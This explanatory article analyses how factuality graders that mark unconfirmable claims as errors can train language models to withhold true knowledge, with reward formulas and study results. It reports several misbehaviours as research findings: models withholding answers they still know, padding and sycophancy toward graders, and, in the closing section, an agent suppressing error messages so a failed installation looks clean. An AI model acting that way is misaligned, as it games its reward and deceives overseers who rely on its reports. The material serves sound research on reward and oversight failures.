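# Penalizing Claims That Graders Cannot Check, and the Risk of Training AI Models to Withhold True Knowledge

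## What does it mean for a grader to be unable to check a claim?

Developers first train large language models on an enormous body of text, then train them further using grades. A grader, which can be a person, another model or a simple program, marks what the model writes, and training makes outputs with good marks more likely. This method assumes that the grader can tell good outputs from bad ones. Often, though, the grader sees nothing wrong with a factual claim but cannot confirm it either. Many grading schemes count such claims as errors, which may teach models to withhold true information or to say whatever the grader already believes.

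A small example of this comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), in which people checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, one short claim at a time. One claim, from the AI search engine PerplexityAI, was that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. The annotator labelled it "Not-supported". Arbore's Wikipedia page does not mention the job, but the page on *Românul* does. Min and colleagues found the mistake when they rechecked 30 rejected claims by hand, and they suspect that the subject's page omits facts like this one because they are too minor.

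That verdict only measured PerplexityAI's accuracy, and nobody trained the system on it. Developers have since used similar checks as training rewards, where a wrong mark also affects what the model learns.

### From a grade to a change in behaviour

The usual machinery is reinforcement learning: the model makes attempts, each attempt earns a number (the reward), and the model shifts towards whatever earned more. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, spell out a variant common in recent factuality experiments, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model answers one prompt several times, and the grader gives each answer i a reward r_i. The procedure then computes an advantage for each answer,

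A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less so. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models this way, scoring 1 for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and 0.5 for "I don't know". In a group of four attempts at one question, three might give the same true answer and one might say "I don't know". If the grader accepts the true answer, each true answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and the abstention about −1.73. If the grader cannot confirm the answer and marks it 0, the signs flip, and training pushes the model away from the truth and towards "I don't know". The update uses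 only the score, not the reason for it, so a true claim that the grader could not confirm has the same effect as a falsehood. Attempts are compared only within their group, so if all four had been identical, the question would have taught the model nothing.

For a trivia question with a known answer, a program can produce the score by comparing the model's answer with the key. Most text has no key, so developers have long relied on people to judge it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the standard method, RLHF, into three steps. People rate or compare a sample of outputs. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. Finally, the language model trains against the reward model, which can grade any number of new outputs without more human work. If the raters tended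 to mark down claims they could not confirm, a reward model that imitates them well will do the same, even for claims no rater saw.

A newer option is to ask a language model for the verdict directly. Such an LLM judge is reference-free if it is given the question and the answer to be graded, but no correct answer to compare it with.

### Uncheckable for whom?

A claim is uncheckable for a given grader if that grader, with its knowledge, tools and time, can neither confirm nor refute it. Another grader might be able to check the same claim. Min and colleagues make their metric relative in a similar way, scoring a claim by whether a chosen knowledge source supports it rather than by whether it is true in some global sense.

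Whether a grader can check a claim depends heavily on the source it uses as evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the same biography claims through the same automatic verifier twice, once with web search results as evidence and once with the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results supported.

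People and programs also fail on different claims. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared human raters with an AI rater that searches the web, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. The AI was more accurate overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. How much one grader can add to another varies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items. Even a single grader can be inconsistent, as in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), where an automatic fact-checker sometimes returned different verdicts on identical requests.

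Sometimes the grader lacks expertise. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) presents an automatic grader that searches Google for each claim and has a language model read the results. One claim held that railways can place extra locomotives along a long train to spread the pulling force. A search result made the same point but called the locomotives "DPUs" (distributed power units), and the grader marked the claim unsupported. A railway engineer would have seen the match. More time does not always make up for missing expertise. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people evaluating machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that human feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass their human supervisors.

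In other cases the evidence exists but never reaches the grader. Song and colleagues also had people judge claims from the short snippets on a search results page. The snippets were not enough to determine whether "Google Angular", a web programming framework, supports dependency injection, because none of them included the fact that Google maintains Angular, which appeared in a notice at the bottom of one of the full pages. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot hand. Raters watched two-dimensional renderings of the hand and could not tell whether it was really reaching for an object, and it learned to move into their line of sight instead.

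A grader may also lack the time to check a claim. The biographies that Min and colleagues collected contained 26 to 41 separate claims on average, depending on the model, and checking a single biography cost about $4. The human raters at Google DeepMind got through about 25 sentences an hour. Employers often pay raters by the item, and Casper and colleagues note that this gives raters a reason to cut corners.

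Some claims can't be checked because nobody has the answer yet, as when historians disagree or a clinical trial is still running. A better search wouldn't settle these claims, though it would have settled the one about Arbore. Other claims are too vague to check. One claim in the *VERISCORE* data concerned "a systematic review" on nicotine from 2019 but didn't say which review, a fault in the claim rather than the grader.

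### Three verdicts, two marks

Song and colleagues split a claim into parts and define three possible results of checking it against evidence. The evidence confirms the claim if it supports every part and contradicts none. It refutes the claim if it contradicts at least one part without also supporting that part. Otherwise the claim is undecided, either because the evidence doesn't address some part or because the sources disagree about it.

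The line between refuted and undecided claims is less firm than these definitions suggest. One generated biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a role in *Cleopatra* (1934). Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's page mentions the other. Min and colleagues classify the claim as contradicted, reasoning that Wikipedia should have mentioned the role if it were real. That inference is fair when the source is close to complete, but it gave the wrong answer about Arbore's newspaper job.

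Most factuality rewards allow only two marks, correct or error, so claims the grader cannot decide must receive one of them. Support-required grading counts a claim as correct only if evidence confirms it, so undecided claims count as errors. Contradiction-only grading counts a claim as an error only if evidence refutes it, so undecided claims count as correct. When an undecided claim is true, support-required grading produces a false rejection, which is a true claim marked as an error. When an undecided claim is false, contradiction-only grading produces a false acceptance, which is a false claim marked as correct.

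| The claim is | Support-required grading | Contradiction-only grading |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Correct | Correct |
| Refuted | Error | Error |
| Undecided, but true | Error (false rejection) | Passes |
| Undecided, but false | Error | Passes (false acceptance) |

Graders of either kind can of course also misread the evidence they have.

The factuality metrics described so far count a claim as correct only if evidence supports it. Song and colleagues began with all three verdicts but merged two of them after a trial on 320 claims, in which human annotators found 176 confirmed, 9 refuted and 135 undecided. Refuted claims seemed too rare to need a separate class. The merged class, "unsupported", therefore held fifteen undecided claims for every refuted one. Amatya and colleagues let annotators choose "Cannot tell from evidence" but counted that label as unsupported, and they state that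 a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one. Jain and colleagues likewise merged "Unsupported" and "Disputed" into "Inaccurate".

The examples above are all measurements, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2026) made the *VERISCORE* check part of a training reward. The reward's accuracy term is F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. An undecided claim raises T but not F, just as a refuted claim does.

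*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses the opposite convention. Chen and colleagues give a whole answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They also describe an answer as correct if evidence supports everything in it, a stricter standard that an answer with undecided claims would fail. They trained the model with the first rule, so undecided claims did not lower its reward.

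An LLM judge that works from memory has no documents to check a claim against. It can only produce a degree of confidence, and whoever sets the threshold decides whether doubtful answers are accepted. Yue and Vance had reason to set it high, because at the default threshold of 0.5 their main judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer everything. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had given 0.96.

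### What training can do to a true claim

False rejections make a true claim less likely to appear in a model's output, and this can happen in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A model penalized for claims the grader cannot check may leave them out. When Chen and colleagues at Meta rewarded only factual accuracy, answers became much shorter and less detailed, since one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty. The model may also hedge. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model in an early run of theirs called him an immigration attorney, said details about his work were "not readily available", and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

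Denial goes further, in that the model disclaims any knowledge of the matter or asserts that the true claim is false. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with most of the Meta reward and asked it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information on him and filled the space with remarks about what garden designers do. The reply earned 0.93 on the accuracy term, close to the maximum of 1. There is no evidence that the model knew more about Suarez than it said. The disclaimer may have been accurate, and the reward may have encouraged only the padding.

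The model may also replace the claim with the grader's own view. Casper and colleagues call it sycophancy when models pander to their evaluators' biases, and they caution that it remains unclear how much RLHF causes it.

Finally, training may damage the knowledge itself. A model that has lost a fact and one that no longer volunteers it both say "I don't know", but only the second is withholding knowledge, meaning true information that it can still produce under other conditions. Yue and Vance distinguished the two cases by blocking the words "I don't know" while the model wrote its answer. After training with the strict judge, their version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, declined to name the capital of the Roman Empire. With the phrase blocked, it answered "Rome", and it also correctly named 94% of the other capitals of former states that it had been declining to name. Training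 did remove some knowledge, since models trained with that judge lost 1.8 points of accuracy across all the new questions even when they had to answer.

Saying that such a model "hides" the capital of the Roman Empire describes its output without implying intent. Training made "I don't know" more likely and some true answers less likely, which is enough to produce the behaviour. Claiming that a model withholds something on purpose requires separate evidence, such as signs that it tracks what the grader believes and chooses its answers accordingly.

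## Why do graders reject such claims, and how often are the claims true?

Developers have a good reason to penalize claims that nobody can confirm, because language models still make things up. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its announcement listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, which OpenAI changed to 2% about three hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI also changed the listed rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%.

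Models can make more errors on questions that attract misinformation. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked eleven models questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Professional annotators could judge 1,179 of the claims true or false, and 21% of those were false. One false claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, when it is free.

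### The case for the penalty

The people who read such answers are poorly equipped to catch the errors. The annotators in the Japanese study had about nine pages from vetted websites to consult for each claim, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim, and they still could not settle 29% of the claims. Someone who asks a chatbot whether baking soda cures cancer has less time and fewer sources, and cannot tell a fluent invention from an obscure truth. If the model leaves out a true detail, the reader might still find it elsewhere, but the reader may act on a detail that the model invents. On this view, a model should follow the rule that editors set for reference works and assert only what a source can support.

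Penalizing only claims that sources contradict would also leave most inventions unpunished. Nobody publishes a denial that a minor architect won a prize in 1931, so a model that invents the prize is unlikely to be contradicted. In the trial by Song and colleagues, a grader following this rule would have passed 311 of the 320 claims. Inventions are less likely to be contradicted when a subject has few sources, so training on these grades could reward a model for inventing details where readers are least able to notice.

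Amatya and colleagues documented a milder form of this with the Meta reward, which gives little weight to relevance and so let the remarks about garden designers in the Diego Suarez biography pass. Even when they trained with the reward's relevance term included, 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and biographies with more of these claims earned higher rewards. Models trained with other rewards padded their answers about as often, so the Meta reward may have tolerated the habit more than caused it, which is less worrying than tolerating invented claims would be.

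### How the automatic graders label a claim

The procedures of three widely used automatic graders, FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, penalize claims the graders cannot check. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps they share. A language model splits an answer into short claims, the grader retrieves evidence for each one, and a language model marks each claim supported or unsupported. The graders differ in which claims they extract and where they look for evidence.

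FActScore, which its developers built for biographies, breaks text into "atomic facts", each containing a single piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. It extracts every fact and leaves pronouns as they are. Song and colleagues give the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which makes sense only to someone who knows whose biography it came from. If Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, FActScore counts it as not supported.

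SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia so that it can grade answers on any subject. It reuses FActScore's extraction prompt and adds two steps. A language model first rewrites each claim to replace vague references with names, then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. Claims that fail the relevance check are not graded, and Song and colleagues found that the check sometimes removes verifiable claims. If a claim passes but the grader cannot decide whether it is supported, it counts as unsupported.

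Because SAFE extracts every claim in an answer, its list before the relevance check can include "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". No search could confirm either claim, so both count against the answer if they stay on the list.

VeriScore tries to avoid this by extracting only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to identify it. The extracting model works through the answer sentence by sentence, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence for context, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. The grader then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results to a language model, which labels the claim supported or unsupported. Song and colleagues also tried a prompt with a third verdict for undecided claims, but the models performed worse with it.

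| Grader | Claims it marks | Evidence | Mark for an undecided claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every short statement in a biography | Wikipedia | Not supported |
| SAFE | Statements that pass a relevance check | Google Search results | Unsupported |
| VeriScore | Only statements of fact that a source could confirm | Titles, snippets and links of up to ten Google results | Unsupported |

VeriScore therefore does not penalize a model for claims that no source could confirm, but it still penalizes claims that a source could confirm but that ten snippets do not.

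Graders rely on so little evidence partly because checking claims takes a lot of time and computation. Rajendhran and colleagues found that an average answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, which requires 14 calls to the extracting model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifying model. Grading one answer takes around 100 seconds, and training with such a grader requires many thousands of graded answers. Reading whole documents for each claim would take far longer. VeriScore marked 32% of the claims in one of Rajendhran and colleagues' two datasets as unsupported, and 41% in the other.

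### What the rejected claims turn out to be

Amatya and colleagues tested those verdicts by having two of the authors label the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. The two saw each claim's context and up to ten search results, and had to judge from those results without using their own knowledge or searching further. When they agreed with each other, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim but only 65% of its decisions to reject one.

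The retrieved evidence supports the other 35%, but VeriScore misread it. Most of these claims are probably true, but the annotators did not check that. The 65% are not necessarily false, because the annotators also counted a claim as unsupported when they could not decide it from the evidence. If the search missed the proof of a true claim, the audit counts its rejection as correct. The 35% therefore covers only claims rejected because VeriScore misread the evidence, and leaves out true claims rejected because the search missed the evidence.

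The 35% figure is also rough. The published percentages imply that the annotators agreed on about 80 rejected claims, so 35% is roughly 30 claims. The researchers drew equal numbers of claims from each combination of verdict and relevance, which gives irrelevant claims more weight than they have in ordinary answers. The two annotators also disagreed on 22% of the claims they both labelled for support, and the calculation excludes all of those.

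Missing evidence may cause more false rejections than misreading does. When Amatya and colleagues switched the evidence for the biographies from web search to Wikipedia, precision, the average share of supported claims per answer, fell by about twenty percentage points. For the model with no factuality training, precision fell from 35% to 14%, and the number of supported claims in the average biography fell from 12 to 5.5. Two of the training methods went from ranking below that model to ranking above it. A grader that sees only the subject's Wikipedia article would reject about three fifths of the claims that the web supports. The comparison with misreading assumes that most of those claims are true, which web support does not prove.

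Misreading can be common even when the grader has the right document. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) gave five automatic checkers pairs of claims and documents that people had already labelled. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, GPT-4-turbo rejected 32% of the supported claims. A small specialized model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, reached the same average accuracy with nearly the opposite pattern, rejecting more of the supported claims but also catching more of the unsupported ones.

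All five checkers tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source, which puts a model that explains something in its own words at a disadvantage. Checkers with short input limits also read long documents in pieces and look for one piece that supports the whole claim. If half the support is on page 2 and half is on page 40, no piece is enough. To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia made Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B read in pieces. For claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single piece, more than 10% of the checker's verdicts changed to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed to supported.

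These checkers are older, and their main fault was accepting unsupported claims. On 9 of the 14 datasets, they were more than ten points worse at catching unsupported claims than at recognizing supported ones. A developer who reads only the false-rejection figures could conclude that graders are too strict and overlook that many of them also accept many errors.

### How many undecided claims are true?

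The Japanese dataset gives the clearest count of claims that stay undecided after a careful human check. Three annotators judged each claim, and if any one of them found that the evidence supported or refuted it, that verdict overrode "not enough information". An undecided label therefore usually meant that none of the three could settle the claim. Even so, 559 claims (29.2%) were undecided. Only two claims in the whole dataset had no page to inspect, so empty searches explain almost none of these cases.

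Support-required grading would mark all 559 undecided claims as errors, along with the 250 that the evidence refuted. If p is the share of undecided claims that are true, then 559p/809 of the rejections would fall on true claims. That is about 54% of rejections if undecided claims are true as often as the ones the annotators could settle (79%), and about 21% if only 30% of the undecided claims are true.

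The real value of p is probably below 79%, because sources usually contain some evidence of true facts but not of invented ones. The labels don't indicate how far below, because the annotators recorded only "not enough information" for these claims. The count also depends on which sources Niwa and colleagues allowed. They accepted evidence only from 1,397 approved domains and several classes of official and corporate site, and they excluded PDF files, the format of many government reports. A wider search would presumably have settled some of the 559 claims.

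The annotators could not settle 29% of the claims that directly answered the question and 28% of those that gave supplementary information. Leaving out the undecided claims would therefore deprive readers of direct answers as well as asides.

### Specialists as graders

A developer could replace the snippet-reading program with someone who knows the field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on reports by deep research systems, which are AI agents that search the literature and write long syntheses of it. They recruited PhD-level specialists in subjects such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each specialist proposed six research questions in areas where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI systems wrote six reports in reply, and the specialist chose the three they felt most confident judging.

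A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden test items with known answers. The researchers made the false items by altering real sentences from the reports, for instance by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attributing a finding to the wrong source. For the true items, they chose narrow claims with an explicit citation and confirmed that the cited work supported them. The specialists knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly without help.

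Four in five of the hidden claims were false, so a specialist who marked all of them unsupported would have scored about 80%. Wrongly rejected true claims can account for at most 20 of the 39 percentage points that the specialists lost. The rest must come from errors on false claims. The experiment therefore gives no false-rejection rate, but it weakens the assumption that an expert's mark on a difficult claim is close to the truth. It also gives defenders of the penalty a reason to distrust confident acceptance, because about half or more of the mistakes were on false claims. The specialists' accuracy reached 90.9% when they later audited AI checkers' verdicts over four rounds.

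Time seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Huang and colleagues note that checking one claim in such a report can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

### Where false rejections concentrate

Graders often find nothing about little-known people and places, so they reject claims about them. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained model's average precision was 35% on biographies and 62% on general factual requests. The gap arises partly because models invent more about people who rarely appear in their training data, and partly because searches find less evidence about them, so correct and false rejections both increase. The grader gives undecided claims the same mark whether they are true or invented. A search for an obscure person may also return pages about a better-known person with the same name, which makes claims even harder to check.

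Graders reject specialist explanations for a different reason. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims, half accepted by VeriScore and half rejected, from GPT-4o's answers to "explain like I'm five" questions and its continuations of recent non-fiction books. The accepted claims read like sentences from an encyclopedia. For the rejected claims, the search results didn't mention some part of the claim or the connection between its parts, but no evidence directly contradicted any of them. One rejected claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Nothing in the results mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the period.

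Splitting such claims further does not help graders check them. One answer said that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A grader can confirm the victory and the reputation separately but still have no evidence that one solidified the other, which is what the sentence asserts. Claims from explanatory answers were also longer, averaging 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies. A model trained on these grades could learn to list facts without explaining how they are connected.

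Some of these rejections come from shallow searching. Huang and colleagues built a checking agent that retrieves documents, queries them in detail and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. On their own benchmark of research claims, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE.

New results are the hardest to check because a recent discovery may have only one source, and a grader with a frozen collection of documents may not have it. The Wikipedia copy that Amatya and colleagues used for their second check of the biographies dates from 2023, and for another test they rebuilt an index from December 2021. A true claim about anything later would usually count as unsupported. Live search reduces the delay, but a grader can still find an older paper, treat its conclusion as settled, and mark a model wrong for stating a later correction. Huang and colleagues warn that checking whether a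 cited text supports a claim ignores the possibility that the text is outdated or disputed.

A grader assessing research that nobody has done yet has no evidence to find and must rely on judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree in such judgments about AI safety. A language model wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% among the post-discussion scores that researchers felt strongly confident about. It was 77% for the final test, which contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

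The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong at practical tasks, scored near chance. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points, so the models are hard to rank.

A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair test. By that reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. The test treats whatever the researchers preferred as the correct answer, so if a model chose a promising idea that they had underrated, its choice would count as an error.

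## When does the penalty make silence the best policy?

Whether a model gets more reward by making a claim or leaving it out depends on how sure the model is of the claim, how often the grader errs and how large the penalty for a rejected claim is.

Suppose a model believes a claim with probability p. The grader accepts true claims at rate a and false claims at rate b. An accepted claim earns 1, a rejected claim loses L, and silence earns 0. The chance that the grader accepts the claim is q = pa + (1 − p)b, so asserting it earns q − (1 − q)L on average. That is more than zero only if

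pa + (1 − p)b > L/(1 + L).

With a perfect grader, a is 1 and b is 0, and the condition becomes p > L/(1 + L). The penalty then works as developers intend, because L sets how confident the model must be before it answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule with a threshold that the user chooses. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer adds 0.15 to the score and a mistake subtracts 0.85, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 85% confident.

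An imperfect grader can make silence the best policy even when the model is certain of a claim. At p = 1, speaking is better than silence only if a > L/(1 + L). If L = 1 and the grader can confirm only 30% of true claims, the expected score for speaking is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Learning more about the subject would not raise that score, because the model is already certain.

Equivalently, a model that is certain of a claim should state it only if L is below a/(1 − a). If the grader were GPT-4-turbo, which rejected 32% of the supported claims on one of Godbole and Jia's datasets, L would have to stay below about 2.1. A developer who wants answers only above 90% confidence would set L = 9, and a grader that accepts 85% of true claims would then give a model that is certain an expected score of −0.5. A heavier penalty for guessing therefore requires a grader that rejects fewer true claims.

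The acceptance rate also varies with the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites an automatic grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. At L = 1, a model certain of its answer would still gain 0.02 on average by answering a hard problem. At L = 2, it would lose 0.47 on average, though easy problems would still be well worth answering.

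### The rule with measured error rates

If the grader accepts true claims more often than false ones, the belief at which speaking and silence earn the same is

p* = (L/(1 + L) − b)/(a − b).

Yue and Vance published the error rates needed to calculate when silence is the best policy. Their scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining are equivalent to L = 1, because doubling each score and subtracting 1 gives 1, −1 and 0, and GRPO's rescaling removes the difference. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this three-way reward puts the break-even belief at 0.5 however hard the question is. That holds for a perfect grader. The rates below are for Yue and Vance's main judge on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, which Llama answered before training.

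| Share of answers the judge accepts | True answers accepted (a) | False answers accepted (b) | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (default threshold) | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 64% | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 49% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 37% | 0.44 | 0.02 | None is high enough |

At the default threshold, almost any guess has a higher expected reward than silence, which fits the finding that models trained this way learned to answer everything. At the strictest setting, the rule implies that models should never answer, but the trained Llama models still answered about 39% of new PopQA questions.

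Part of the reason is that 0.44 is an average. At the strictest setting, Yue and Vance's judges accepted between 13% and 45% of the right answers about capitals of former states, and between 54% and 92% of those about present-day capitals. The first range is below the 50% threshold at L = 1, and the second is above it. The models mostly stopped answering questions about former states and kept answering those about present-day capitals.

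### If undecided claims score zero

So far an undecided claim has counted as an error. Suppose instead that it earns 0, the same as silence. If the evidence confirms 30% of true claims and refutes 30% of false ones, and L is still 1, asserting a claim earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average. Asserting then beats silence whenever the model's belief p is above 0.5, and a model that is certain of a claim averages +0.3 for asserting it, up from −0.4.

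The evidence is the same throughout the next table. Only the mark for undecided claims changes.

| Mark for an undecided claim | Average score if the claim is true | Average score if it is false | When asserting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (−1) | −0.4 | −1 | Never |
| Zero | +0.3 | −0.3 | Above p = 0.5 |
| Correct (+1) | +1 | +0.4 | Always |

The result in the middle row holds only if the two rates are equal, which is rare because sources seldom contradict invented claims. If the evidence refutes only 10% of false claims, the expected reward for asserting a claim is 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), and the break-even belief falls to 0.25. The model would then gain on average from making some claims that it rates as probably false.

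A heavier penalty L for refuted claims can compensate. If the evidence confirms a share c of true claims and refutes a share d of false ones, the break-even belief is Ld/(c + Ld), so L = 3 brings it back to 0.5 in this example. But c and d are different for claims about a head of state and claims about a minor architect, so a single L cannot suit both. Any proposal for a neutral mark has to account for this variation.

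### If the model has to answer

The same poor grader can teach the truth when silence is not an option. In Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, the model can give only right or wrong answers, and the analysis follows the probability x of a wrong one. Under GRPO it changes at the rate

dx/dt = −η · (a − b)/σ · x²(1 − x)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever a is larger than b, wrong answers die out. Noise makes this slower but does not change where it ends.

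A grader with a = 0.3 and b = 0 passes that test easily. True answers average −0.4 and false ones −1, so GRPO favours the true ones. But if the model can also say "I don't know" for a reward of 0, that response beats both. Evidence that a noisy grader still improves a model at programming or mathematics, where the model has to attempt a solution, is therefore of little use for predicting how the grader would affect a model that is free to abstain.

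Training with noisy grades also tends to produce lower scores than the equation predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, the model scored 20.8 after training with clean grades. At a − b = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2023 talk about truthfulness. He began with fine-tuning a model to imitate answers written by people. According to a report on the talk by The Decoder, a technology news site, this training mostly teaches the model what to do with facts it already has. Suppose the written answer says that the spin-off film about Han Solo is called *Solo*, but the model has never encountered that fact. The model then learns to supply a title whether or not it knows one.

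The mismatch can also have the opposite effect and teach a model to withhold what it knows. Yoav Goldberg (2023) gives the example of a model trained to copy GPT's answers. Where GPT abstained because it didn't know the answer, the copy may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered. The people who collect the training answers can't easily prevent either outcome, because they don't know what the model knows.

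Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, because it grades answers that the model draws from its own knowledge. Goldberg suggests a very high score for correct answers, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for mistakes, but warns that this "is not easy to get right" because models may overuse "I don't know". With this scheme, which is essentially the reward analysed above, labelers no longer need to know what the model knows, but they must be able to tell whether its answer is true.

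The Decoder's account of the talk lists labelers who lack the information to verify a statement among the complications, and it quotes Schulman as saying that human approval follows "what's convincing, what sounds right". OpenAI's reward model at the time also predicted only which of two answers a person would prefer, and gave no good measure of how much better it was. A developer using such a model has no L to set, so the penalty for an unconfirmed claim is whatever the raters' preferences imply.

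### When the grader sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe a more general version of the problem. A person judges an AI agent from a partial view of its work, such as a log file. The person forms a belief about what they couldn't see and tends to prefer whichever behaviour seems more valuable under that belief. Standard RLHF then favours the policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) that looks best to this person, which may not be the best one.

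How good a policy looks equals its true value, plus the amount by which the person overestimates it, minus the amount by which the person underestimates it, all taken on average. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best, and define two failures:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy increases overestimation and looks better than the best policy does.
- *Overjustification*: the policy reduces underestimation and has a lower true value than the best policy.

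Their theorem covers cases where each situation always produces the same observation. If no policy both is best and looks best to the person evaluating it, the learned policy, which is the one that looks best, must show at least one of these failures. Its true value is lower than the best policy's but its apparent value is higher, so the person must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

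In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can turn off error messages during the installation, so that a failure leaves the same log as never having tried. Let s be the probability that the person, seeing that log, assigns to a hidden failure, and let r be the extra harm of hiding one. The person values that log at 1 − s(5 + r) and a logged failure at 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure scores better than showing it whenever s is below 5/(5 + r).

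With r = 5 and a suspicion of 0.2, for instance, a hidden failure looks worth −1 when its true value is −9, which is deceptive inflation. More suspicion stops the agent from hiding errors but can cause the other failure. If the CUDA installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should install the drivers and stop. A very suspicious person reads the resulting log as a cover-up, so RLHF selects an agent that attempts the installation with full logging just to avoid that suspicion.

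In a second example, an agent is asked to install NumPy, a Python library, and the installer logs only errors by default. A successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on verbose logging, which adds clutter that the person does not want. A person who distrusts an empty log ends up with the clutter, while one who trusts it ends up with an agent that skips the installation. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on both examples, the agents' behaviour switched where the theory predicted in all but four cases, all involving NumPy.

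None of this requires the agent to model the person's mind. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definitions deliberately leave out the agent's internal processes and assume only trial and error.

### From log files to factual claims

The quiet NumPy installation is the closer parallel to an uncheckable claim, because the agent did something valuable that the person cannot see. Verbose logging corresponds to padding an answer with proof that the reader does not need.

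Leaving out a true claim also fits the definition of overjustification, although the name suits it badly because the model justifies nothing. Suppose a claim is worth 1 to the reader but receives an average mark of −0.4 from the grader. If we treat the mark as the grader's estimate of the claim's value, the grader underestimates it by 1.4. If the model drops the claim, the true value and the apparent value are both 0. This removes the underestimation and loses 1 point of true value, which meets both conditions of the definition. An invented claim that a lenient grader fails to refute is deceptive inflation.

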